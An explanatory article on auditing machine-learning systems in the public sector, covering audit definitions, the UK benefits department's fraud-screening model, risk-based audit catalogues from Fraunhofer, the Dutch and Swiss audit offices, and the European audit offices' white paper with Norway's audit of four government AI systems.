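# Auditing machine-learning systems: risk-based audit catalogues and tests for discrimination and unexplained decisions

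## What is an audit of a machine-learning system?

Auditing a machine-learning system means examining the system and the organisation that built and runs it, then reporting how far both meet standards set in advance. The system is a computer program that takes its behaviour from patterns in past data. Public bodies use such programs to choose which tax returns or benefit claims to check, and employers use them to sort job applicants. A fault in such a program can affect every case it handles. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Jan Roar Beckstrom, a data scientist at Norway's national audit office, counts "mass production of incorrect or discriminatory decisions" among the risks. He was introducing a white paper that five European audit offices wrote for their own profession.

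### A model that selects claims for checking

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to screen these requests for likely fraud. The National Audit Office explains how the screening works in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), and the case illustrates most of the terms an auditor needs.

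The department starts with training data, which are records of past requests whose outcomes it knows. Each record contains features, which are the facts about a claim that the model may use, and a target, which in this case is whether the request proved fraudulent. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the known outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model produces a score for each new request. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry in the government's public register of algorithms, the score is the probability that the request is fraudulent.

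A threshold turns the score into an action. Suppose the department set it at 0.30. A request scoring 0.05 would go to payment unless another check stopped it, while one scoring 0.41 would wait for a caseworker, who looks at all the evidence and makes the decision. Someone in management has to choose the threshold, because the data don't determine it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also holds up more honest people.

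Developers also need to know how well the model will perform on new requests. A model can fit its training data too closely and learn patterns that occur only in those cases. Sandu, Wiersma and Manichand (2022), in *Time to audit your AI algorithms*, describe the symptom as a lower error in training than in testing. To check for this, developers usually keep some of the old records out of training and use them only to measure performance. This held-out test set is less reliable for fraud models, because a department learns the truth only about claims that somebody has checked. DWP therefore also sends its caseworkers a random control group, mixed in with the high-scoring requests and with the scores removed. Using this comparison, it found the model around three times more effective than random selection in 2024-25.

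When a person has written the rule for selecting cases, such as "Review every claim where declared savings changed by more than £5,000", an auditor can read it, ask who approved it and predict what it will do. DWP has used what the National Audit Office calls "simple business rules", along with random selection, for its Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. A learned model has no conditions written by a person. The Smith Institute's *algorithm auditing opening the black box* points out that the model's assumptions come from the training data and remain implicit, so an auditor has to probe its behaviour on unseen cases. The two approaches overlap, since DWP's analysts also use data to generate the business rules. DWP's approach is also changing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department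 was testing a model to choose cases for review, with staff still making every decision.

Selection for review is milder than an accusation. In a written answer of October 2026, published under UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister stated that the department uses no machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But a person whose request the model refers for review must still find and supply more evidence, and their payment is delayed. The median delay was one day for requests that caseworkers went on to approve.

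### The parts of an audit

The professional definition comes from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world body of national audit offices. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) describes an audit as a systematic process of objectively gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether actual conditions "conform to established criteria". For the advances model, the subject matter would be the model and the office procedure around it. A criterion might be that the department tests the model for unequal treatment every year, or that no age group is referred more often than the fraud in that group warrants. Evidence could be the training records, a file of scores and outcomes, or interviews with caseworkers. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to reach a finding.

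INTOSAI's definition also requires three parties: the auditor, the responsible party (the audited body), and the intended users, such as a parliament or the public, who will rely on the report. These users must be able to see the criteria, because otherwise they cannot judge how much a good result means.

INTOSAI distinguishes direct reporting, in which the auditor does the measuring, from attestation, in which the auditor checks measurements that the audited body has already made and presented. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies the same distinction to algorithms. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but checking the audited body's own tests is cheaper when a competent internal team has already done the work.

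Even a thorough audit does not give certainty, and the wording of its conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states whether the subject complies, while with limited assurance the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest that it does not. A news report could easily describe either conclusion as clearing the system.

The National Audit Office's 2025 report illustrates the parts of an audit and how much depends on the choice of criteria. The auditors asked whether DWP had made the progress it expected in reducing overpayments and was well placed to reduce them further. These are value-for-money criteria. The report also includes a fairness finding from DWP's own published analysis, that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. It does not establish whether the model discriminates unlawfully, because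 the auditors did not set out to answer that question.

### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

The analysis behind that finding is DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment and an example of a developer evaluating its own system. The department chose the measures, ran them on its own data and judged the results. It concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it would retrain the model. Self-evaluation does not necessarily make the figures less reliable, and DWP published them even though they were unflattering. But the people who chose the criterion and drew the conclusion all had a stake in the model.

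An impact assessment identifies in advance who might be harmed and how. Organisations usually carry it out internally, and it produces a list of risks in order of priority. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* contrasts this list with the result of an audit, which has to be a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

Certification can follow an audit. An approved body declares that a system meets a standard, and outsiders rely on the declaration without reading the evidence. Certification requires a standard, and often there isn't one. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, heard in its consultations that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, adds that a certificate goes out of date quickly. Some organisations retrain their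 models weekly or even daily, and the performance figures behind the certificate may no longer hold after retraining.

In practice people use the word "audit" for all of these. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds "no settled understanding" of what an algorithmic audit is, and notes that laws may use the term for anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. The confusion was still present in 2026, when *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of published audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role and that most of the work resembled evaluation more than formal auditing.

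### Who audits

Internal auditors work for the organisation that uses the system. They know where the records are, and they can step in before a model goes live. Sandu and colleagues observe that internal auditors have tended to look "around" the algorithm, at roles and procedures, and seldom "through" it at the model itself. Outsiders also tend to discount internal auditors' findings, partly because organisations rarely communicate the results, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes.

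A hired firm is formally independent, although the audited body usually pays its fee. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Drawing on experience of performing these audits, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* allows the audited body to pay the auditor if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest apply, as they do in financial auditing. The European Union's AI Act gives a similar role to notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk systems.

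National audit offices, known as supreme audit institutions, get their authority from a legal mandate and typically report to a parliament. Among regulators, the UK's competition authority can demand data and code from a company, and the UK's data protection regulator can run tests on a company's premises. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) credits academics and civil-society groups, which have no such powers, with pioneering the methods it recommends to regulators. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica, for example, compared an American tool's predictions of reoffending with what happened over the following two years.

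DWP's model has had similar scrutiny from outsiders. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis that showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also obtained internal documents and, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, called the disparities bias, a word the department avoids. None of this would count as auditing under *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, since the outsiders had no formal access to the system and gave nobody assurance. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the outsiders made the disparities public when the department had chosen not to publish its 2024 analysis.

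### Auditing the process and auditing the product

A process audit examines how an organisation governed and built a system, while a product audit examines how the system behaves. The DRCF calls the first a governance audit, which checks policies and documentation, and the second an empirical audit, which tests inputs and outputs. It adds a technical audit, which examines the code, data and training method and can be used to assess either the process or the product.

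At DWP, a person makes every decision, caseworkers do not know whether a referral came from the model, and the department reviews fairness regularly. The model still referred older claimants more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, and the referrals of older claimants were correct less often. The department's procedures were sound, and they produced the analysis that revealed the problem, but they did not make the model's referrals even-handed.

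A good test result also does not show that the process is sound. The test covers only the cases the auditor tried, on the version running that day. The National Audit Office points out that DWP has to keep reassessing fairness because it feeds the outcomes of reviews back into its model. If an organisation kept no record of versions and let anyone retrain the model, an auditor could infer little about this month's decisions from last month's clean result. A bad result in a test of outputs generally does not reveal its cause.

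The two kinds of answer can differ on nationality without contradicting each other. The IMA, a body that monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK after Brexit, looked into the advances model and closed the matter in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records DWP's assurance, based on classified material, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". A year earlier, DWP's own figures had shown that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Both can be true, because other features may vary with nationality. The assurance and the figures also cover different groups, and DWP had planned to retrain the model in between, so the assurance may describe a changed system.

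### Why discrimination and opacity are harder to test

Some audit tests are easy. For backups, the criterion might be that staff copy the claims database every night and can restore it within a day. The auditor reads the log, asks for last Tuesday's copy and watches a technician restore it. Two auditors would seldom disagree about the result.

They may disagree about what to look for when an audit covers discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than others because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race or disability on which the law restricts differences in treatment. A model would discriminate directly if it added points to a claimant's score for being a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a model scored claims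 higher when the claimant had a short address history in the country. Recent migrants would face most of the reviews, even though the model had no field for ethnic origin. Address history would be acting as a proxy variable, a recorded feature that carries information about an excluded one. Whether that is unlawful depends on the justification. Under British law, the rule must be a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, and no calculation can settle whether it is.

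The advances model raises several such questions. It uses age, the only protected characteristic among its features, on the grounds that age can affect the size of the advance. British law, unusually, allows an organisation to justify even direct discrimination on the basis of age. DWP states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

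Auditors can also disagree about what the statistics show, because fairness has several formulas that can conflict. After a referral, caseworkers turned down people who are not UK nationals about as often as UK nationals. DWP wanted a group's referral rate and its rate of confirmed fraud to rise together, so it counted this result against the model. An auditor who asked only that referrals prove right equally often in both groups would have passed the model.

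A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced a result, and the problem for an auditor is one of evidence. One source of opacity is secrecy. DWP withholds seventeen fields of its entry in the public register under freedom of information law, including the model's name, its architecture and the description of its training data. The department has a reason, since fraudsters could use the details. An auditor with legal powers may be able to see the withheld information, though perhaps not be free to publish it.

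Poor records can also limit an audit, because a legal right to see documents does not help if nobody wrote them. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data and tests as time-consuming and optional. Without that documentation, an auditor may be unable to establish where a data set came from or why the team dropped a feature.

A large model can be hard to explain even when its files are complete and open to the auditor. It may combine thousands of internal numbers to produce one score, none of which is a reason on its own. An auditor can read them all and still be unable to tell a claimant why the payment stopped.

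## How is a risk-based audit catalogue built?

An audit catalogue lists risks and, for each one, the questions, evidence and tests an auditor uses to examine it. No audit team has time to test everything about a machine-learning system, so auditors using a risk-based catalogue spend more time on the bigger risks. This idea is older than machine learning, and financial auditors have a formula for it.

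### The audit risk model

For a financial auditor, audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error. It has three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can only assess the first two, because they depend on the audited body, but can reduce detection risk by testing more.

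Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% chance of wrongly giving a clean opinion. She puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so her tests can miss a serious error no more than one time in eight. If better internal checks brought control risk down to 0.25, the limit on detection risk would rise to 0.25 and she could test less.

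Suppose the error would appear in 2% of case files and she would always recognise it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen files contain no example is 0.98 to the power *n*. She needs 103 files to bring that chance below 0.125, but only 69 to bring it below 0.25.

With machine learning, the inputs to this calculation are judgements. Auditors can draw on decades of experience with payrolls, but they have examined far fewer models, and retraining can change a model between audits. One careful auditor might put inherent risk at 0.5 and control risk at 0.3, while another puts them at 1.0 and 0.8. The first can accept a detection risk of 0.33 and read 55 files, while the second needs a detection risk of 0.0625 and has to read 138.

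An error and the failure to catch it can also have the same cause. A developer who never thought about disabled applicants will probably not collect data on them or test the model on them, so a team's generally good record of checking is weak evidence about this particular risk. Discrimination also seldom shows in a single file, because one rejected application looks much like another. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of them.

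Auditors' catalogues for machine learning drop the formula but keep its reasoning, that auditors should test most where serious errors are likely and the organisation's own checks are weak. They also use "risk" to mean the chance and size of harm to people or public money, rather than the chance that the auditor is wrong.

### Three catalogues

The most detailed of the three comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, which first published it in German in 2021. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sorts the risks into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It is written for both developers and outside assessors, and each assessment covers a single application.

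The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch supreme audit institution, built the framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) from existing standards. The framework has five perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls such as passwords and back-ups, and ethics. Ethics is addressed through the questions under the other four. The Court intended the framework for its own later work, including *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

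The newest catalogue is the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Artificial Intelligence Audit Guide*, dated 20 May 2026, which lists the white paper by five European audit offices as further reading. The guide has three risk dimensions: trustworthiness, which covers much the same topics as the Fraunhofer catalogue; cost-effectiveness, which concerns whether the system is worth its price; and competencies, which concerns whether the staff can run it. It divides these dimensions into thirteen risk areas, each with questions about the planning, development and operation of a system.

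The headings in an audit catalogue depend on who is doing the audit. A recruitment model that was fair and reliable but cost more than the clerks whose work it took over could do well in a Fraunhofer assessment, but Swiss auditors would report the cost because their office must check that public money is spent economically.

### Describing the system and rating its risks

An auditor begins by describing the system and deciding what counts as part of it. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish the model from its "embedding", the ordinary software that feeds it data and acts on its output. In a recruitment system, for example, the model might score applications and a separate program might then discard any with a missing certificate. An auditor who tested only the model would miss a fault in the second program. The description also records the system's purpose, how far people supervise it, whether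 it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used.

In the Dutch framework, the answers to seven general questions determine which of the sixty or so detailed questions apply. The general questions include whether the algorithm uses personal data and whether it acts without human involvement.

The next step is to identify who could be harmed and how. For fairness, Poretschkin and colleagues start from the grounds in Germany's equal treatment act, including ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity. The assessor considers whether each is relevant to the system, then adds any other group that the particular use puts at risk. For a recruitment model, these might be people returning to work after years of caring for a relative, whose CVs have gaps. The law doesn't list this group, so identifying it requires knowledge of how recruitment works.

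In the Fraunhofer method, the auditor then rates the risk in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. This step is called a protection requirements analysis. For fairness, the rating is high if the system controls access to essential services or has wide-ranging effects on personal rights, as with visas, university places and automated lending. It is medium for software that suggests whom to tag in a photograph, and low for software that predicts machine failures.

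If the assessor rates a dimension as low, they give reasons for the rating and do not examine that dimension further. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, on the grounds that if errors didn't matter, a random number generator could replace the system. For the other dimensions, a mistaken low rating can leave a real risk unexamined. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues rate personalised advertising as low for fairness. That seems right for shoes but is much less obvious for job vacancies, where the choice of audience affects who gets to apply.

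The Swiss Federal Audit Office has no such scale. Its auditors concentrate on the areas where they suspect the greatest weaknesses, based on earlier findings and the context. They may defer the other areas if they give reasons, and they must record the choice in the audit plan so that readers can see what the auditors left out.

### From a risk to a test

An auditor needs more than a list of risks to test a system. AIC4, an earlier catalogue for cloud-based AI services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), covers topics such as robustness, data quality and bias. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that it neither specifies the requirements on these topics nor explains how to assess whether a particular system meets them.

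To set a criterion for fairness under the Fraunhofer method, the assessed organisation first writes down what fairness means for its system, including which differences in treatment are acceptable. For example, an insurer may have good reason to consider a customer's age when pricing a policy, but pricing car insurance by gender is undesirable. The organisation then chooses a statistical measure that fits this meaning, from a list of nineteen definitions or from elsewhere, and sets a target range. It must justify each choice.

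The catalogue contains no pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation. A common measure called BLEU compares a machine's translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A German standards roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, where a mistake does more damage.

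Once auditors have a criterion, they can write the question and name the evidence they need. For example, the Swiss guide warns that a recruitment system trained on historical data might invite women to interview less often. One of its questions for the development phase is whether anyone explicitly tested the trained model for discriminatory effects on relevant groups. Without a criterion, a "yes" would be enough. If the criterion is that the invitation rates of equally qualified men and women may differ by no more than three percentage points, the auditor knows to ask for the test data and the invitation rates, and can rerun the comparison. A gap of seven points would then be a finding, even if the model had been tested. The three-point limit is invented, and choosing the right measure is harder than this example suggests.

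Some audit questions are much more helpful than others. One row of the Dutch framework concerns target leakage, which happens when a model's features include the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a fraud model might have a field that shows whether the claimant has a repayment plan. If officials open such plans only after they have established fraud, the model would appear very accurate on old cases but be useless on new ones. An auditor with this question knows what to look for in the list of features. Another row reads "Is there no undesirable bias in the data?" This question is important, but it doesn't explain what counts as undesirable or how to find it.

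The Fraunhofer catalogue uses three types of evidence: documentation, test reports and descriptions of processes. It groups them by whether they concern the system's data, model, embedding or running operation. An assessor can rely on the developer's test reports or run the tests independently.

### The recruitment example, worked through

The Swiss guide follows one imaginary system through every phase. The system sorts job applications for a government office, and line managers make the final decision. In planning, the office decides that the system must correctly preselect at least 90% of incoming applications to reduce manual work. In development, the trained model reaches an accuracy of 85% on a separate test set. In operation, an automatic alarm alerts the team if accuracy falls below 80%.

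The Swiss Federal Audit Office gives these figures in three separate boxes and does not comment on how they fit together. An auditor would have to. A catalogue row for them might look like this:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system wrongly screens out suitable applicants |
| Rating | High, because it affects access to employment |
| Criterion | At least 90% of applications correctly preselected, as set in planning |
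| Question | Did the system meet this minimum before it went live, and would monitoring reveal a fall below it? |
| Evidence | Planning document, validation report, approval decision, alarm settings |
| Test | Rerun the model on the held-out applications; simulate a fall in accuracy and see when the alarm sounds |
| Result | 85% at validation; alarm only below 80% |

In a batch of 1,000 applications, the plan allows 100 errors. At its validation error rate, the model would make about 150. The alarm goes off only when there are more than 200, twice what the plan allows.

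The auditor could therefore report that the office put the system into use five points below its own minimum and set an alarm that cannot detect a breach of that minimum. The auditor might recommend improving the model, or having the responsible manager approve a lower target and explain why.

Before signing this, she would have to find out whether somebody had already approved the lower target. If the steering committee looked at the 85%, decided that the system still saved enough work and recorded its reasons, the failure largely disappears, although the alarm still needs an explanation. If there is no such record, the finding is more serious, because nobody can say who accepted the extra errors. The organisation also seems not to have specified in advance what it would do if the system missed its reliability requirements, which is one of the Swiss planning questions.

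She would also check that the three percentages measure the same thing. "Correctly preselect" and "prediction accuracy" sound alike, but the first might count only the applications the system puts forward. The size of the test set matters too. If it held 200 applications, the margin of error on the 85% would be about five points either way, so the true figure could be very close to the target. With 2,000 applications, the margin would be about one and a half points, too small to explain the shortfall.

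The criterion itself may be poor. If only one applicant in ten is suitable, a program that rejects everybody is right 90% of the time, so it would meet the target without finding a single suitable candidate. An auditor who noticed this would also ask for the share of suitable applicants whom the system rejects. The alarm can monitor true accuracy only if somebody also reviews a blind sample of rejected applications, similar to the British benefits department's random control group.

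### Combining the results

After completing many such rows, the auditor has findings of varying severity, and readers want an overall result. Averaging the scores, the obvious method, can hide a serious failure. If a system scores 9 out of 10 on five dimensions and 2 on fairness, its average is 7.8, which most people would consider good even though the system turned some applicants away unfairly.

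In the Fraunhofer method, the assessor decides whether the remaining risk in each dimension rated medium or high is negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. If any of these risks is unacceptable, the assessor must not call the application trustworthy, however well it does on the other dimensions. If every remaining risk is negligible, the application is trustworthy.

A non-negligible risk is acceptable only if it results from reducing another risk. For example, a bank might use a simpler model that its experts can interpret, even though it predicts less accurately who will repay. If the organisation can plausibly show that the trade-off was barely avoidable, and explains its priorities, the assessor may still give a positive verdict. A system with a real weakness can therefore pass if the organisation argues its case well, and "unacceptable" has no numerical definition.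 But the assessor has to name the weakness and justify accepting it, which averaging the risk ratings would not require.

The Dutch framework uses scores to assess how far an organisation has reduced the risks of a particular algorithm. The Netherlands Court of Audit tested the framework in 2020 on a decision tree that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controlled entry to a site or building. The test was meant to improve the framework, so the auditors published general observations and no verdict on any of the three systems. The Swiss office prescribes no total score and tells auditors to consider the dimensions together, because a shortage of skills can undermine both a system's trustworthiness and its value for money.

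### When the paperwork is good and the system isn't

Audit catalogues give a developer with good documentation an advantage over one with a good model but poor documentation, because documents are the easiest things to count. All eight fairness measures in the main part of the Fraunhofer chapter call for documentation, and only three also call for tests. A system can get a positive result before anybody uses it, because at that stage the assessor considers whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient and does not have to see it working. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an assessment during operation should check that the processes exist and are effective.

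The Dutch trial shows that poor documentation can also understate what officials know. For one of the three algorithms, the documentation did not make the principles and requirements clear to the auditors, yet the officials in charge had a basic understanding of how it worked. That knowledge would be lost if those officials left. The gap was more serious for IT controls, where two of the three owners could not provide sufficient proof that they had the risks under control. One cause was that an outside supplier managed the algorithm, and officials assumed that the supplier had proper controls but did not know.

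Auditors can reduce the problem by asking what happens in practice. The Swiss Federal Audit Office warns that formally assigning responsibilities is not enough, and has auditors ask whether anyone monitors how far staff assess the system's recommendations themselves rather than simply accepting them. An organisation chart doesn't show this, so the auditor would have to check how often staff overrule the system, or watch them at work.

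### Who rates the risk?

In risk-based auditing, someone has to rate the risk before the checking starts, and this is often the organisation with the most to gain from a low rating. This is a bigger weakness than the reliance on paperwork, which can at least be checked.

The best evidence on how such a catalogue is built comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All of them replied, listing 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The organisations also estimated each system's risk category under the European Union's AI Act. They rated 30 as high-risk and most of the rest as minimal-risk.

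The Court pointed out that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk category, because systems outside it are not subject to the Act's strict requirements. The ratings were also poorly supported. The organisations had made no risk assessment for 28% of the systems, and it was unknown whether they had made one for another 26%. A third of the systems that they themselves rated high-risk had no assessment. Because there was no common instrument, the existing assessments ranged from privacy checks to the organisations' own methods.

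The survey shows that organisations had a motive and an opportunity to rate systems too low, but not that any did so on purpose. The Court relied on what the organisations reported and did not check whether it was correct or complete. Some wrong ratings may instead come from sorting systems partly by how sophisticated they are. Presenting the survey, van Noordt (2024) quotes what appears to be one organisation's reply. It had rated relatively simple AI, and AI with no external impact, as "minimal" and advanced image and text processing as "limited", and it expected to reclassify some systems later. The Act's high-risk category depends largely on what a system is for, so even a simple model can belong in it if it helps decide who gets a benefit.

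In *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), Ergin, a member of parliament, asked whether the incentive that concerned the Court also worried the Dutch government. State Secretary Szabó answered that it did not, because every system has to comply with the law and an organisation that wrongly classifies a high-risk system can face sanctions. He added that the government's internal auditors and the Court also help to reveal risks.

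A penalty for misclassification does give organisations a reason to rate their systems correctly, but it deters them only if somebody is likely to notice the offence. When Szabó wrote, ministries were still working out who would supervise the Act, and he confirmed that the organisations themselves were responsible for classifying their systems correctly. An auditor who accepts their ratings lets the audited body decide what the audit will cover. It would be safer to take a random sample of the systems rated low and rate them again from scratch. If several of them turn out to decide who gets a benefit or a job, the remaining ratings should be checked too.

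### Comparability and cost

Defenders of catalogues can reply that auditing without one is worse, because each auditor then chooses questions by experience and taste, and nobody can compare the results. Almost all the ministry officials who completed the Netherlands Court of Audit's questionnaires for the 2021 report wanted a single set of guidelines for the whole government. Officials at three ministries objected that generic standards would not work. The Court answered that the risks in its three trial algorithms were fairly generic, even though the algorithms did very different things. Three is a small number to generalise from, as the state secretary at the time hinted in his response. But a decision tree and a facial recognition system both need an owner, a stated purpose and somebody who controls access.

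He also wrote that controls create administrative work and that the government had to balance uniform rules against the particular needs of each ministry. The Court replied that common standards would help ministries share knowledge and so leave them more room for their own solutions.

The strongest argument for rating risks is that it saves effort. Many of the 433 Dutch systems do tasks such as transcribing interviews or searching internal documents, and fully auditing every one would take up time needed to audit a benefits model. Poretschkin and colleagues say that leaving out low-risk dimensions makes an assessment more efficient, and that taking every measure in their catalogue is usually neither feasible nor proportionate. The Swiss office likewise expects less detailed cost-benefit figures from a project that is still exploratory.

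Tailoring a catalogue to each system brings these savings but makes systems somewhat harder to compare, because they face different tests. Under the Fraunhofer method, two recruitment models could go through the same assessment steps and both be rated "trustworthy", even if one had to keep the gap between men's and women's invitation rates below two percentage points and the other below ten. A reader would have to look up the thresholds to learn which model treated women better.

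## What does the European audit offices' white paper ask auditors to check?

In 2020, the supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published *Auditing machine learning algorithms: a white paper for public auditors*, an audit catalogue they had written together. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in its own *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject.

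### Origins and later versions

The offices wrote the white paper before they had many machine-learning systems to audit. Daniel Lambauer explained in the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that the UK office seldom saw machine learning in government decisions but expected to see more. Beckstrom adds that public auditors had little guidance at the time. The five offices therefore drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and published research. Their cooperation began shortly before the white paper; German auditors joined in 2019, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Valuable impulses & ground-breaking ideas*.

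Auditors can use the Excel tool that accompanies the catalogue to put together a questionnaire for a particular audit. For a purchased system, for example, an auditor might leave out questions about building the model and ask for the supplier's test results instead.

Lambauer also wanted public bodies to read the catalogue, as "fair warning" of what auditors would look for. An agency that expects auditors to ask why it chose a model is more likely to write down its reasons when it makes the choice.

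The offices updated the white paper in 2023 and later produced a new catalogue and helper tool with Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU). The National Audit Office's *Opinion* page dates the announcement to 25 February 2026. The scope has widened from machine-learning algorithms to AI systems in general. The catalogue covers six areas: governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation. The National Audit Office presents it as a set of checklists for each stage of a system's life, which public bodies can use to plan their own checks from the start.

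The announcement does not mention generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The six offices have discussed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but as a tool for auditors. TCU's *Seinc and Setid promote international debate on the use of AI* describes one such discussion at a regular meeting of the group.

Norway's office adapted the white paper for an audit of AI across the central government. The results are in the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The auditors studied four systems closely:

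| Organisation | What the system does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration | Predicts errors in tax deductions and selects taxpayers for a check | Built in-house |
| Labour Inspection Authority | Estimates the chance that inspectors will find serious violations at a business | Built in-house |
| Public Service Pension Fund | Estimates survivors' pensions, so that caseworkers can check their own calculations | Built in-house |
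| St. Olav's Hospital | Classifies cells under a microscope to help diagnose cancer | Bought from a supplier |

In all four, a person makes the final decision.

### Three common problems

The five offices identified three problems with the way public bodies acquire and run their models. The first is that developers often concentrate on improving a numerical performance measure and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. Suppose a tax office wants a model to select returns for checking, and asks for the highest possible share of them to contain an error. One model reaches 42% using 300 features, and another reaches 40% using twelve. The developers would choose the first, because nobody has asked them to consider anything else. But the second would be easier for staff to explain, and lawyers could check all twelve of its features in an afternoon.

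The owner of a model, who is responsible for the work it supports, rarely builds it. If the owner does not explain to the developers what the work requires, the National Audit Office warns, the model can raise costs and slow down routine tasks. A tax office with enough staff for 5,000 checks a year would gain little from a model that flags 20,000 returns without ranking them. Norwegian agencies had run into this problem. *Kunstig intelligens*, the full audit report by Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, includes among the difficulties they listed that when one part of an organisation builds a system for another, this affects what users expect and how much training they need.

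Public bodies without their own developers also depend on outside suppliers, and may take on a model without knowing how to maintain it or whether it complies with the law. St. Olav's Hospital, for example, was the first in Norway to buy this kind of AI-equipped microscope, so it had no earlier specification to copy. The medical department that set the requirements knew little about AI, and because the AI was only one part of the equipment, the hospital chose the microscope on other grounds. The hospital then adapted it to its own samples and was unsure whether the safety certificate still covered it.

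### The questions, area by area

The table below follows the six areas of the 2026 catalogue. Its questions are shortened from Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which Norway's auditors based on the white paper and on the Dutch framework of 2021. The evidence and the people to ask are examples and would vary between organisations.

| Area | Risk | Typical question | Evidence | Person to ask |
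|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Nobody takes responsibility for the system | Who owns it, and do they act as its owner in practice? | Project mandate, minutes of decisions | The owner |
| Data | The training records differ from the cases the system will handle | Do the data represent the intended use? | Description of sources, comparison with current cases | The data manager |
| Model development | Nobody can reproduce the model or justify the choice of it | Did the developers compare it with alternatives? | Code, settings, results of the comparison | The lead developer |
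| Evaluation before use | The agency launches a model that performs too poorly | Did the agency agree and document performance targets? | Dated targets, test report, approval | The manager who approved the launch |
| Change control | Someone alters the model without checking the effects | What must happen before anyone changes the code or model? | Version history, approvals | The IT operations manager |
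| Operation | Performance declines and nobody notices | Does anyone monitor the output? | Monitoring reports, records of errors | The staff who use the results |

Much of the work on governance is ordinary project auditing. Beckstrom suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants leave. Neither question requires statistics. Riksrevisjonen adds life-cycle management, which means planning the time and staff a system will need from design to retirement, including for retraining the model. Its auditors found that the three in-house projects had clear purposes and phased plans, but none planned for the system's whole life. The agencies replied that small projects with few developers had less need for traditional planning. That is reasonable for a pilot, but less so for the tax model, whose first version went into use in 2014.

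One of the main concerns about data is groups with few training records, because a model usually performs worse for them. Norwegian fishermen, for example, have their own tax deduction. If they supplied only 50 of 10,000 records, the model would have little data for learning what a fisherman's normal claim looks like. The overall accuracy would barely show the problem, because even getting every fisherman's return wrong would lower it by only half a percentage point.

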